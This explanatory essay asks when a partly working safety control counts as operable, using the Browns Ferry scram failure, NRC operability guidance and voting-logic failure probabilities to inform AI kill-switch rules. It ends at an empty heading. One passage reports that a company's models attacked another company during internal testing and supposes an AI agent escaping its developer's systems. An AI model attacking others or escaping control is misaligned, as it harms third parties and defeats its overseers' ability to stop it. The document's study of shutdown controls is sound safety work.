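# When does a partly working safety control count as operable? Criteria from other industries and their use for AI shutdown

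## What is a partly working safety control, and why does it need a rule?

A safety control is the equipment, and often the people, that can bring a dangerous process to a safe state, where it does no further harm. Nuclear reactors have control rods, oil wells have valves that seal off the pipe, and companies that run AI models have ways to cut off the computers or the users. A control's safety function is the result it exists to produce, such as a stopped reactor. A demand is an occasion when the control has to act. Most safety controls have more than one path to their result, and each path is a complete chain from signal or command to effect. When some paths work and others don't, somebody has to decide whether to keep relying on the control, and the number of broken paths is a poor guide to that decision.

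### The Browns Ferry shutdown

Early on 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, were shutting the plant down to repair a leaking feedwater pipe. They reduced power to roughly a third and inserted ten control rods, which absorb neutrons and so stop the chain reaction. Then they pressed the buttons for a scram, which should drive in all the remaining rods within seconds. The rods on the west side of the core went in, but 76 of the reactor's 185 rods, all on the east side, stopped short, according to the inspection report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1980).

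Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, written for the NRC office that studies operating experience, traces the failure to water in a pipe that should have been nearly empty. A piston moves each rod. In a scram, high-pressure water enters below the piston and pushes the water above it out into a large pipe called a discharge header. The east and west halves of the core have separate headers, and that night the east header was already almost full. Lanik estimates that it had about 40 gallons of free space, for about 90 rods that each expel about three quarters of a gallon in a full stroke. Those rods moved until the space ran out and the pressure above the pistons matched the pressure below.

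Resetting the scram closed the valves from the rods and let the header drain, so the operators reset it and tried again. After 94 seconds of draining, a second scram left 59 rods not fully inserted. After another 53 seconds of draining, a third left 47. The header then drained for 160 seconds before an operator switched a bypassed water-level trip back to normal, which triggered a fourth, automatic scram. All the remaining rods went in, 14 minutes after the first command. Between scrams, the operators also tried to drive the rods in one by one. They were blocked by an interlock that enforces a fixed order of rod movement to prevent a different kind of accident, because the partly inserted rods were out of order.

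Nobody established why the water was there. Investigators cut the drain pipe open in six places and found no blockage. The location of the level switches helps explain why nobody had noticed the water. They sat on a small tank on the west side, connected to the east header by about 150 feet of two-inch pipe with a fall of less than two feet. Lanik's office concluded that the switches could not have protected against water building up in the east header even if every drain had been clear.

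### Why counting paths does not settle the matter

Much of the scram system worked perfectly that night. Blue lights on the control panel showed that the inlet and outlet valves had opened for every rod, so the command had reached all of them. This part of the system has redundant paths, each able to perform the whole function alone. If the air valves that release a particular rod stick, backup valves vent the air supply for all the rods, and that rod still goes in. This redundancy didn't help the east-side rods, because they all needed the same header. The designers had divided the rods electrically into four groups spread evenly across the core, but the plumbing divided them into an east half and a west half, so one fault in the plumbing could affect all the rods on one side, regardless of their electrical group.

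Other parts of the same system have complementary paths, which each cover only part of the function, so all of them are needed. During a scram, two vent valves and a drain valve must all close to keep hot reactor water inside the system. Lanik's office found that if one valve failed to close, coolant could, under some conditions, escape outside the containment with no way to stop it. A system with four such valves would still have an opening if only three closed.

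The rods fall somewhere between these cases. A core can tolerate a few rods failing to go in, but how many depends on where they are. NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), sent to operators of similar reactors five days after the event, instructed them to start a sequence of emergency actions if 30 or more rods, or just five *adjacent* rods, failed to go in nearly all the way. Five rods are under 3 percent of the total at a reactor like Browns Ferry 3, so a count would show 97 percent of the rods working even when the failure called for emergency action.

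Whether two paths are redundant also depends on how demanding the function is. The same bulletin covers the standby liquid control system, a backup that stops the reaction by pumping in a neutron-absorbing solution. The NRC counted it as fully operable only with both pumps working, and asked plants to review raising its flow to the safe maximum, with both pumps running if possible. The same two pumps are redundant if one pump's flow is enough, but complementary if the plant needs their combined flow, in which case losing either one loses the function.

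A control also depends on support systems, the power, air, cooling or drains it needs to act. At Browns Ferry, compressed air holds the scram valves shut, and a scram works by cutting electrical power and releasing the air. A complete loss of air or power therefore inserts the rods and puts the plant in its safe state, but this design can cause an occasional spurious trip, a shutdown when none was needed. The designers limited these trips by using two channels; a signal in only one gives a "half scram", which moves no rods. After the event, Lanik's office realised that a *partial* loss of air could be worse than a total one, because valves could drift slightly open and leak water into the headers without moving any rods. At two gallons a minute from each of 185 drives, the leak would fill the roughly 600 gallons of discharge space in under two minutes, and a scram after that might not move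 any rods.

The safety function mostly worked on 28 June. The NRC's inspectors judged that the first scram had stopped the chain reaction in the core as a whole, and they found no fuel damage. But detector readings did not rule out that part of the east side was still critical, and the shutdown margin required by the plant's licence "was not immediately available". The reactor had also started from low power, which made the demand easier to meet. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #107*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the outcome might have been different had the plant needed to stop within seconds. That seems right, because rods that normally travel 90 percent of the way in under three seconds took 14 minutes. The control's performance that day is therefore weak evidence that it would work under the harder demands it was built for.

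### Degraded, operable, permitted to continue, compliant

People discussing a partly working control often treat four questions as one: whether it is degraded, whether it is operable, whether operation may continue, and whether anyone has broken a rule. The answers can differ, as they did after Browns Ferry.

A control is degraded when it is worse than its designers intended, whether or not it can still do its job. This control was clearly degraded, and within five weeks the NRC had proposed classifying the event as a major degradation of essential safety equipment.

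The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, in essence defines a control as operable if it can perform its specified safety function and everything it depends on also works. The NRC accepts that a degraded control may remain operable even when its chance of failure has risen, provided there is still good reason for confidence in it. The agency allows no intermediate or undecided status. By this standard, the Browns Ferry scram system was already inoperable, without anyone knowing it, when operators pressed the buttons.

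A safety control can be wrongly labeled operable even after people have checked it. At the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska, workers finishing maintenance on a cooling loop chained and padlocked two valves closed, although the instructions called for them to be open. A second operator assigned to verify the work missed the mistake. Operators then declared the loop operable, and the plant ran for 89 days with it impaired, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cooper*.

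The first two answers don't determine whether operation may continue, which is a matter of permission. US reactor licences typically let a plant run for a limited time with one of two redundant trains inoperable. Regulators can also permit operation despite a weakness in the design. After 1980, other reactors with similar discharge systems kept running while their owners prepared permanent changes, some of which were not due until December 1983. In the meantime, the NRC required extra monitoring of the headers. Lanik's office said that the interim equipment and procedures at Browns Ferry did not restore the protection that the original design was thought to give, but NRC staff still judged continued operation acceptable.

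The inspectors at Browns Ferry found no broken rules, even though seventy-six rods had stopped short and the required shutdown margin was missing. The owner had reported this properly and followed its procedures. A plant can also have a compliance problem without a physical one, for example if it misses the deadline for a periodic test of equipment that works.

Even specialists can misunderstand the term "operable". In April 1980, eleven weeks before the Browns Ferry event, the NRC sent every power reactor licensee a letter, *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), because there might be "some misunderstanding regarding the use of the term OPERABLE". The licensees had been running reactors under licences that used the term.

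### What hangs on the label

Calling a control inoperable has consequences that calling it degraded may not. According to the NRC's *Operability Guidance*, the owner of a nuclear plant may have to shut it down, or take other steps the licence permits, until the condition is corrected. The label can also trigger reporting. After Browns Ferry, plants had to notify the NRC within 24 hours whenever certain backup systems were "less than fully operable". Where the law requires a working control, the label may also determine whether someone pays a penalty. An operator who is unsure therefore has a reason to call the control operable.

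It is hard to establish how much that reason matters in practice, as the dispute over the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio shows. The dispute concerned the lid of the reactor vessel, which is not a shutdown control, but the decision was of the same kind. In 2001 the NRC wanted plants at high risk of cracked nozzles in the lid to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator asked to run past that date, and NRC staff agreed. The NRC's inspector general (2003) concluded that the delay was "driven in large part" by a wish to reduce the financial impact of an early shutdown. The NRC rejected that account and called most of the findings unjustified and misleading, though it acknowledged shortcomings related to unexpected corrosion of the lid.

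The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, criticised the NRC for having no guidance written for deciding whether a plant should shut down. NRC staff instead used guidance meant for licence changes, and did not always follow it. This criticism holds regardless of who was right about motives. Without a test fixed in advance, it is very difficult to show afterwards whether financial or engineering concerns decided a close case. This is the main argument for having a rule, and it applies to honest operators as much as to dishonest ones.

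A rule that treats every doubt as a failure creates its own risks. The change of state during a plant shutdown can itself go wrong, and the NRC recognises in its manual that some shutdowns bring no matching benefit to health and safety. If a plant shuts down during severe weather, when the electricity grid is already weak, the public may be worse off. The NRC can therefore, in limited circumstances, choose not to enforce a licence condition that would force a needless shutdown. If the doubtful equipment is the shutdown system itself, stopping the plant may also mean relying on that system.

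This became a practical question for AI in July 2026, when two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to make developers keep a means of shutting down their models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that the bill came days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked the company Hugging Face during internal testing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four actions that a developer must be able to carry out, from suspending a single account to shutting the system down, but has no test for how well each must work when some of the paths behind it are broken. Such partial failures will probably be common, because Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, expect different incidents to need different switches, and an AI agent that has escaped its developer's systems may require several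 at once.

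## How do nuclear regulators decide whether degraded equipment is operable?

The most developed written test is in Chapter 0326 of the NRC's inspection manual. The NRC wrote it for its own inspectors, but the plant's owner is responsible for the decision. When someone finds a fault, a senior reactor operator on shift decides whether the equipment is operable. Engineers may prepare the analysis, and inspectors review a sample of the decisions afterwards.

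The test applies to equipment that a plant's technical specifications require, and to anything that equipment depends on. Technical specifications are the part of an operating licence that lists what must work in each state of the plant, and what the owner must do when it doesn't. The NRC's regulations define the limits in these specifications as the "lowest functional capability or performance levels" needed for safe operation. Designers usually provide more than this minimum, so equipment can be degraded but still operable. Suppose a pump delivers 1,000 gallons a minute when new, and the licence requires 800. If wear cuts the flow to 900, the pump is degraded but, as far as flow goes, still operable. If the flow falls to 790, the pump is inoperable even if it still runs smoothly.

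### The two parts of the definition

The definition of "operable" covers both the equipment's specified safety function and its support systems, including power, cooling, lubrication and instruments.

The word "specified" narrows the first part, because a plant's licensing documents describe many functions and the technical specifications depend on only some of them. For example, a station battery that falls short of the NRC's rule on total loss of alternating current may still be operable, because that rule is separate from the battery requirements in the technical specifications. The NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Resolution of Degraded or Nonconforming Conditions* (2008), an earlier version of the guidance, also requires equipment to start in time, work in the physical conditions of the accident, and last for its mission time, which is how long the safety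 analysis relies on it to run. A pump with a mission time of a day is inoperable if it starts but fails after an hour.

The second part covers support systems, whether or not the technical specifications list them. Deciding which ones count takes some knowledge of the plant. For example, the NRC says safety equipment may need a ventilation system in summer but not in winter, and electric pipe heating in winter but not in summer. An owner who uses the season to decide whether a system is needed has to review that reasoning periodically.

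One failed support system can disable equipment in several places, so staff must first check whether the plant has lost a safety function. If cooling water fails in one train (a redundant set of safety equipment), they must check that the matching equipment in the other train isn't out of service for an unrelated reason. Either outage might be routine by itself, but together they could leave the plant with no working train.

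### The presumption of operability

Once the senior operator has declared equipment operable, the NRC presumes that it stays operable until contrary information appears, and periodic tests support the presumption. The presumption ends only when a fault has a "substantive" (non-trivial) effect on the equipment's function, either during the mission time or in an accident that would call on the equipment. An inspector's question or the mere discovery of a fault isn't enough to end it.

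Equipment that loses the presumption of operability can still be operable, but the owner must give a further basis for calling it so. If the equipment has plainly failed, for example because it has no power or did not pass a required test, the operator must declare it inoperable without further analysis.

Faults at other plants are harder to deal with. If a supplier formally reports a defective part and names a plant that has installed it, that plant may lose the presumption of operability. But sometimes the owner learns only that a similar component elsewhere has broken internally, where the damage can't be seen directly. The owner may then look for side effects that such a break would cause, and the NRC accepts their absence as support for operability. If the break would cause no detectable side effects, the owner can compare the component's running hours, maintenance and past failures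 with those of similar units.

The presumption of operability is only as reliable as the tests and inspections behind it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2012), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, describes a backup core-cooling system installed at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in 1983. Its electrical breakers were inside the reactor containment building, with devices to open them if they overheated. In 2011, workers discovered that the temperature setting of those devices would have made the system useless in an accident. A presumption of operability would have applied to the system for the 28 years before workers found the problem.

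Without the presumption, a plant might test constantly to be sure its equipment was operable. Some tests put equipment out of action while they run, so less of it would be available.

### What counts as reasonable assurance

Once equipment can no longer be presumed operable, the owner needs "reasonable assurance", based on the evidence collected, that it can perform its specified safety function. The NRC expects "a high degree of confidence" but not certainty, and it attaches no number to either phrase. The evidence can be an analysis, a full or partial test, operating experience, engineering judgment or some combination.

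Much of the work is finding out how much margin the real equipment has. Designers calculate with the minimum strength that a grade of steel must have. An engineer assessing a damaged structure may instead use the strength recorded on the test certificates for the steel in it, which may be higher. The NRC also accepts more realistic computer models than the original designers used, if the owner checks them against the approved method to make sure they don't overstate performance.

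Owners have less discretion over equipment whose failure would matter most. If a pipe or vessel that holds the reactor's coolant has a flaw outside the accepted engineering standards, the owner should declare that pipe or vessel inoperable and can't use general engineering judgment to argue otherwise. Some pumps and valves also have numerical limits, such as a minimum flow or a maximum closing time. If a pump misses its limit, the owner must declare it inoperable before recalibrating the instruments and retesting, unless an instrument was obviously faulty during the test.

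### Three rules that limit judgment

Nuclear regulators treat equipment as either operable or inoperable, apparently because the licence's required actions and time limits begin only when equipment is inoperable. A third label such as "under review" would trigger none of them, so a plant could keep running for as long as the review lasted.

The rule still leaves uncertainty while someone gathers facts and the plant keeps running. The NRC (1991) addressed this period in Generic Letter 91-18, sent to all reactor owners. It expected owners to make most decisions immediately and most of the others within about 24 hours. Meanwhile, an owner could keep treating the equipment as operable only if they reasonably expected the finished analysis to confirm that it was. Otherwise, the owner had to declare it inoperable at once, but could reverse the decision later. Because serious doubt counts against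 the equipment, some sound equipment will spend time labelled inoperable, and a plant may occasionally have to shut down as a result.

The NRC also bars owners from calling equipment operable because the accident it guards against is unlikely. In a hypothetical example, the accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year, and a sound pump fails on 1 demand in 100. The yearly chance of an accident in which the pump fails is then 1 in a million. If the pump is completely dead, that chance rises a hundredfold to 1 in 10,000, which still sounds small. Without the rule, an owner could cite that figure to call the dead pump operable.

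The NRC's reason is that the definition concerns capability, so anyone applying it has to assume that the accident has happened and the equipment must act. The accident has to come from the plant's design basis, which includes the accidents its designers had to plan for. Owners have to combine several accidents only if the licence requires it. They may argue about how the equipment would behave, but not about how likely the accident is. Since 2015, for example, they have been able to rely temporarily on a seismic margin assessment, which estimates whether equipment could survive stronger shaking than the plant's design earthquake.

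Owners may still use accident probabilities to decide how urgent a repair is and to justify longer allowed outage times, so the rule doesn't force plants to treat tiny risks as serious ones. In 1991 the NRC listed the probability of needing the safety function among the points an owner could raise when asking to operate outside its licence. An unlikely accident can therefore be a reason to keep running with inoperable equipment for a while, but it can't be a reason to call that equipment operable. Barring probability from operability decisions seems well founded because it keeps a fact about the equipment separate from a decision about risk.

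The last of these rules is that operators can't stand in for automatic equipment that protects a safety limit, which is a bound on an important quantity such as reactor pressure. The regulations require a trip setting that lets the automatic equipment correct the problem before the plant crosses the limit. A person might not notice the signal, understand it and reach the right switch in time. Operators may still do whatever they can to make the plant safe, but the owner can't count on that when deciding whether the automatic equipment is operable.

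For other functions, an owner may temporarily rely on manual action if it has written procedures and has already trained people to follow them. The owner must also compare the manual action with the automatic one in detail, including whether operators would recognise the signal, how long they would take, how many people the shift would need, and whether a design feature such as an automatic reset could interfere. For work in a remote part of the plant, the owner must allow for travel time, radiation, heat, noise and poor visibility.

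These conditions address practical problems, such as the design quirk at Browns Ferry, where an interlock blocked the operators. In 1991 the NRC wrote that it did not expect many owners to succeed in substituting manual action for automatic action. The current chapter omits that forecast but keeps the conditions, and the NRC still expects the owner to stop relying on manual action promptly once the automatic equipment is fixed.

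### Losing redundancy without losing the function

Many reactor safety systems must meet the single-failure criterion, which requires that they can still perform their function after any one failure. The NRC counts several failures with one cause as a single failure. Two pumps that share a cable therefore don't meet the criterion if damage to the cable would stop both. Designers normally meet the criterion by providing at least two redundant trains.

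A system that can no longer withstand a further failure may still be operable, because it may still be able to do its job today. The NRC therefore evaluates the lost protection rather than taking it as proof that the system is inoperable.

If a pump breaks in one train of a two-train cooling system, that train is inoperable, and the licence typically gives the owner a limited time to repair it. The design still meets the single-failure criterion, because it includes a second train and the repair will restore the broken one. If engineers instead discover that both trains depend on one vulnerable cable, the system may well be operable, because both trains work, but the design has never met the criterion. Under Generic Letter 91-18, an owner in this second situation had to decide promptly whether the system was operable and promptly correct the design, but the regulations set no fixed deadline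 for either.

The second plant could therefore run longer with its weakness than the first, although one more failure could remove the cooling function at either. This difference is partly defensible, because any serious fault in the remaining train would remove the function at the first plant, while only damage to the cable would do so at the second. Whether the second plant is safer depends on how likely that damage is, which the label "operable" does not reflect.

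When plant owners judge operability, they have to include consequential failures, which are failures that the accident itself would cause. The NRC's example is a pipe that breaks, whips around and disables a pump the plant needs to cope with the break. If an accident would disable the equipment needed to deal with it, that equipment is inoperable even if it passes every test beforehand.

### A diesel generator with a hot bearing

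An example in the NRC's chapter shows how the steps fit together. During a routine test of an emergency diesel generator, staff notice that a bearing is running hotter than usual, though its temperature is below the alarm setting. The senior operator decides that the presumption of operability still holds, which may be reasonable on those facts.

To change that decision, an inspector needs credible technical evidence, not just unease, and it must be new or different from what the operator considered. Examples are a rising trend across earlier tests that nobody had noticed, or a manufacturer's limit below the alarm setting. Suppose the inspector finds both. The manufacturer's limit is 90°C, and the test ended after four hours at 80°C with the temperature still rising by one degree an hour.

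The generator's function is to supply power when the normal supply fails, and in a similar example from 2008 the NRC gives it a mission time of 30 days, or 720 hours. At one degree an hour, the bearing would reach its limit after another ten hours. That is a substantive effect, so the presumption no longer holds, even though the generator passed its test and might pass several more. In the 2008 example, where the warning sign is vibration, the NRC likewise says that a test lasting a few hours can't by itself show that a worn bearing will last a month.

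The owner now needs reasonable assurance that the generator would run for the full 30 days. If a longer test shows the temperature levelling off at 85°C, and the manufacturer's data support running the bearing at that temperature, the owner could call the generator operable but degraded and schedule a repair. If the temperature keeps rising and nobody can show that the bearing would tolerate it, the generator is inoperable.

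The owner has to assess the generator as if the grid had failed, even if the grid hardly ever fails. The owner also needs a sound basis for confidence now, so a manufacturer's promise of a report in two weeks isn't enough. The condition of the plant's other diesel generator matters for how long the plant may keep running, but even if it's perfect, it doesn't make this generator operable.

The NRC lets owners use temporary compensatory measures to maintain or restore operability. Extra cooling for the bearing could qualify, but only if it would still work with the grid down. Having someone watch the thermometer would give earlier warning of a failure, but it wouldn't keep the power on. The owner should also check whether the other generator has the same kind of bearing and the same trend.

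The generator is itself a support system. Read literally, the definition in the NRC's 1980 letter would make every pump that relies on an inoperable generator for emergency power inoperable too, each with its own time limit. The letter avoided this by letting an owner treat those pumps as operable if their normal power supply worked and all their counterparts in the other train were operable. If a counterpart was also out of service, the plant had to shut down unless the owner fixed the problem in time.

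### How the test changed between 1980 and 2019

The NRC issued the 1980 letter because technical specifications mostly dealt with outages one at a time. They did not cover combinations of outages or the loss of support systems, and there were too many possibilities to list. The agency therefore wrote a general definition of "operable" and asked owners to propose, within 30 days, licence changes adopting it.

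The letter settled how the definition applied to electrical power, but people kept asking about other support systems. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications STS Section 1, Operability* (1986) therefore confirmed that a necessary support system counts toward operability even when the technical specifications don't mention it. The definition implicitly assumed working support systems in 1980 and explicitly required them by 1991. The 1980 model also included both normal and emergency power, but the current standard definition refers to "normal or emergency" power.

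Even with a definition of operability, NRC staff applied the guidance differently from one inspection to another. The agency gave this as its reason for issuing Generic Letter 91-18 in 1991. The letter set out a process for applying the definition, including the standard of "reasonable expectation" and the limits on the use of accident probabilities and manual action.

Later revisions mostly reorganised the guidance. The NRC (2005) merged the letter's two guidance documents into one to make the text clearer and reflect changes in its regulations, after two public workshops and several meetings with an industry task force. The guidance became Chapter 0326 in 2014, and a 2019 rewrite made it much narrower. The material removed included the separate categories of "immediate" and "prompt" decisions, the material on corrective action, and the assessment of equipment outside the technical specifications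 (NRC, 2019). The manual's table of contents lists no later revision, so the 2019 text was still current in August 2026 (NRC, 2026).

In 2019 the NRC changed the wording of its standard from "reasonable expectation" to "reasonable assurance". Otto (2019), in *Summary of August 1, 2019, Meeting Between the NRC Staff and NEI*, records that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to use "expectation" because plants used that term more often. The agency kept "assurance" but told inspectors that owners might use "expectation". The change probably makes little practical difference, because the explanation of the standard is almost the same as in 2008.

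A less visible change, to the evidence needed to challenge operability, may matter more. The 1991 letter required an owner to examine a deficiency in detail whenever something called the equipment's ability to function into question. Under the current chapter, the presumption of operability holds until there is evidence of a substantive effect, and a question or concern is not enough. This moves some of the burden of proof from the owner to whoever doubts the equipment. It should save effort on trivial faults, but it also makes an early sign of a serious fault easier to set aside.

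### Does the standard leave too much to judgment?

Some of the earliest criticism came from the NRC's own lawyers. Goldberg (1991), in *Reference to Temporary Waivers of Compliance in Guidance Documents on Operability*, passed on their comments on a draft of Generic Letter 91-18. They complained that readers often couldn't tell mandatory steps from recommended ones. They also found it unclear why certain items belonged in an operability decision, and argued that a decision with such regulatory significance should rest on elements with "a sound basis". These comments applied to the draft, which the NRC had about six months to revise before publication.

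Critics outside the agency have focused on results. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) analysed events at US plants in 2010 and concluded that known safety problems, when misdiagnosed or left unresolved, often caused significant events or made them worse. It added that inspectors who find a broken device too often look only at that device, when they should always examine the owner's failings as well. The analysis is good evidence that people misjudge known faults, but weaker evidence against the operability standard itself. Because it starts from bad events, it can't show what share of all operability decisions are wrong, and people could also misdiagnose faults under a stricter standard.

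Under the NRC's guidance, owners must document each determination well enough for someone who knows the technical field to follow the reasoning, which allows independent review. Inspectors then check a sample. Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), the procedure in force since July, they review 13 to 19 decisions a year at a typical site with one reactor and have 87 to 113 hours to do it, or roughly six hours for each decision. They also check for errors that lead to misdiagnosis, such as looking only at the "prominent symptoms" of a fault or relying on overly favourable assumptions.

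Reviewing operability decisions is a reasonable answer to the charge that owners can decide whatever they like, but it is less convincing as a way to make decisions consistent. Two experienced operators could look at the same bearing temperatures, reach opposite conclusions, and each write a defensible explanation. A numerical threshold would reduce such disagreement only if engineers knew how often bearings with that kind of wear fail, and for many unusual faults they probably don't. Review also can't help with a fault that nobody has noticed. At Oconee, there was no decision about the breaker settings to review until workers discovered the problem in 2011.

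## How many paths must work, and how much protection is lost when one fails?

Engineers at refineries, chemical plants and oil platforms judge shutdown systems partly by their probability of failure on demand. This is the chance, averaged over time, that a control fails when it is needed. To calculate it, engineers need to know how often a path fails, how often it is tested, how likely several paths are to fail together, and how many paths must signal for a shutdown to trigger one.

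### Voting arrangements

A path can fail to signal when there is danger, which can cause a missed shutdown, or it can signal when nothing is wrong, which can cause an unnecessary shutdown, called a spurious trip. Designers balance these risks with a voting arrangement, written "k out of n", in which the control acts when at least k of its n paths signal.

The simplest arrangement is 1-out-of-1, which has a single path. In a 1-out-of-2 arrangement, either path can stop the process, so the control fails to stop it when needed only if both paths fail. But a false signal from either path also stops the process. If each path gives one false signal every ten years, the plant has a spurious trip about every five years.

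In a 2-out-of-2 arrangement, a spurious trip requires two overlapping false calls, but one silent path is enough to block a shutdown, so the paths are not redundant. The half scram at Browns Ferry works this way. A 2-out-of-3 vote can tolerate one silent path and one false call. A 2-out-of-4 vote can tolerate two silent paths, but still only one false call.

Safety analysts mostly concentrate on paths that stay silent when they should call for a shutdown. False calls mainly cost money, though any unplanned shutdown also carries risks, according to *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026).

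### From fault rates to a probability

Let L be the rate at which one path develops hidden dangerous faults, which would stop it from responding and which go unnoticed until a test or a demand. Let T be the time between proof tests, the periodic tests meant to reveal such faults. The path works immediately after a test, and the chance that it has failed t hours later is close to Lt. That chance rises steadily from zero to LT by the next test, so its average is LT/2.

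A 1-out-of-2 control fails only if both paths have failed. The chance of that is (Lt)² after t hours, and it averages (LT)²/3. This is higher than the square of the single-path average, (LT)²/4, because both paths are most likely to have failed at the same moment, just before the test. A 2-out-of-2 control fails if either path does, which doubles the single-path figure to LT. A 2-out-of-3 control fails if any two paths do. There are three such pairs, each contributing (LT)²/3, so the total is (LT)². A 2-out-of-4 control fails if any three paths do. There are four such sets, each contributing (LT)³/4, so the total is (LT)³.

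The arithmetic so far applies to paths that fail independently, but one cause can disable several paths at once. Lundteigen's examples of such common-cause failures include two pressure sensors that gave wrong readings because technicians had used the same faulty calibration procedure, and two valves that iced up because the buyer had ordered both from the same flawed specification. Engineers allow for this by estimating b, the share of faults that hit all paths, and adding bLT/2 to the formulas for redundant arrangements. Lundteigen puts typical values of b between 1 and 10 percent.

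Suppose L is 0.000001 per hour, T is one year (8,760 hours) and b is 10 percent. Each path then develops a hidden dangerous fault about once in 114 years, and the fault stays hidden for six months on average. The last column of the table includes common-cause failures and applies the other formulas only to the remaining 90 percent of faults.

| Arrangement | Misses a shutdown if | Spurious trip if | Formula without shared faults | Result without shared faults | Result with b = 10% |
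|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | the path is silent | the path makes a false call | LT/2 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 1 out of 2 | both are silent | either makes a false call | (LT)²/3 | 0.000026 | 0.00046 |
| 2 out of 2 | either is silent | both make false calls | LT | 0.0088 | 0.0083 |
| 2 out of 3 | two are silent | two make false calls | (LT)² | 0.000077 | 0.00050 |
| 2 out of 4 | three are silent | two make false calls | (LT)³ | 0.0000007 | 0.00044 |

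One path fails on about 1 demand in 230, and two redundant paths fail on about 1 in 2,200. Losing one of the two makes failure roughly ten times as likely. If the paths shared no weaknesses, losing one would make it about 170 times as likely.

Shared faults account for about 95 percent of the redundant pair's failure probability. For a 2-out-of-3 control with the same values, Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives about 87 percent. Adding more paths barely helps, because the contribution from shared faults stays the same however many there are. With b at 10 percent, redundancy cannot bring the failure probability below a tenth of the single-path figure.

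The more weaknesses two paths share, the less protection the plant loses when one goes out of service, because the second path was adding less protection. A small calculated loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the plant is well protected.

The tenfold figure also assumes that the missing path is out for a harmless reason, such as planned maintenance. If a test reveals a dangerous fault in one path, there is about a 1 in 10 chance that the same cause has already disabled the other. That chance is more than twenty times the normal single-path figure, and it remains that high until somebody checks the other path.

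The simple formulas rest on several other assumptions:

- The paths are identical, and their failure rate stays constant.
- Staff test all the paths at the same time, and the tests find every fault. Incomplete tests would make the real probability higher.
- Repairs leave each path as good as new.
- LT is well below 0.1, as it is here.
- Hidden faults matter much more than faults that announce themselves, and repairs are quick.

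The fuller formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) include detected faults and repair times. One simplification, treating every common-cause failure as a loss of every path, can overstate the danger rather than understate it when there are three or more paths, because a shared cause may disable only some of them.

### Safety integrity levels and fault tolerance

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts controls into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For controls that face few demands, SIL 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 covers 0.00001 to 0.0001. The standard's committee has not published its reasons for these bands. Lundteigen suggests that something that fails more than once in ten demands can hardly be called a control, and that nobody could collect enough evidence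 to support a claim of reliability beyond SIL 4.

In the example, the single path falls in the SIL 2 band and the redundant pair in the SIL 3 band. If the plant needs SIL 3 and one path fails, the control no longer meets its target, even though the remaining path would still work on more than 99 percent of demands.

A complete control also has parts in series. Sensors detect the danger, a logic unit selects the response, and valves or breakers carry it out. If the parts' failure probabilities are small, engineers can add them. In one of Lundteigen's examples, two of three sensors must detect the danger, a single logic unit processes their signals, and either of two valves can stop the flow. Common-cause failures roughly triple the total failure probability, from 0.00075 to 0.0022, and move it from the SIL 3 band to SIL 2. (Lundteigen places both totals in SIL 2, but the lower one is inside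 the standard's SIL 3 band.) Faults shared by the two valves make up more than half of the higher total.

To earn a SIL, a control must meet a minimum hardware fault tolerance as well as the probability requirement. This tolerance is the number of path failures the control can survive and still do its job. For a k-out-of-n arrangement, the tolerance is n − k, according to a textbook chapter from NTNU, so it is 1 for both 1 out of 2 and 2 out of 3, and 0 for 2 out of 2. Under one of the standard's two routes, SIL 3 requires a tolerance of at least 1 and SIL 4 requires 2, according to a summary by the equipment maker PR electronics.

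Testing the single path every month would cut its calculated probability of failing on demand to about 0.0004, which is within the SIL 3 band. The path still could not qualify by this route, because one fault would disable it. Under the standard's other route, a single simple device can qualify for SIL 3 if at least 90 percent of its faults are safe or detected. ABB's *SIL Methodology* lists a further requirement, systematic capability, which concerns protection against design faults and similar mistakes.

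### Leaving a failed path in trip or in bypass

Until staff can repair a failed path in a voting system, they must either set it to "trip", which makes it a constant vote for shutdown, or bypass it, which removes it from the vote. In a 2-out-of-4 system, a tripped path supplies one of the two votes needed, so any one of the other three can complete the shutdown, and the system becomes 1 out of 3. If staff bypass the path instead, two of the remaining three must agree, and the system becomes 2 out of 3.

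With the values used above and no shared faults, tripping the failed path makes a missed shutdown about four times less likely than before the fault, but a single false call now stops the plant. Bypassing the path makes a missed shutdown more than a hundred times more likely, but with shared faults included, it raises the probability only from 0.00044 to 0.00050.

Nuclear plants face this choice during routine tests. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), some plants trip the channel under test, but many now bypass it, which the NRC has allowed for a limited time because the added risk is very small. Curtiss-Wright benefits from this practice because it sells equipment for bypass testing, but the calculation supports its claim about the added risk for a system like the one in the example.

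The choice matters much more in a 2-out-of-3 system. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* that if nobody changes the voting during a repair, the remaining paths form a 2-out-of-2 arrangement. If staff reconfigure the system, the same paths form a 1-out-of-2 arrangement. Two paths work in both cases, but in the example the 2-out-of-2 arrangement is about 18 times more likely to miss a shutdown.

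Staff have no such choice with a 1-out-of-2 control, because setting either path to trip shuts the process down, but they can still decide how much to disconnect for a repair. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair with the same L and T and a repair time of one month. Disconnecting both paths for every repair adds about 0.0015 to the pair's average failure probability, far more than hidden faults do. Isolating only the failed path when the other still works adds less than 0.00004.

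### The Salem failures of February 1983

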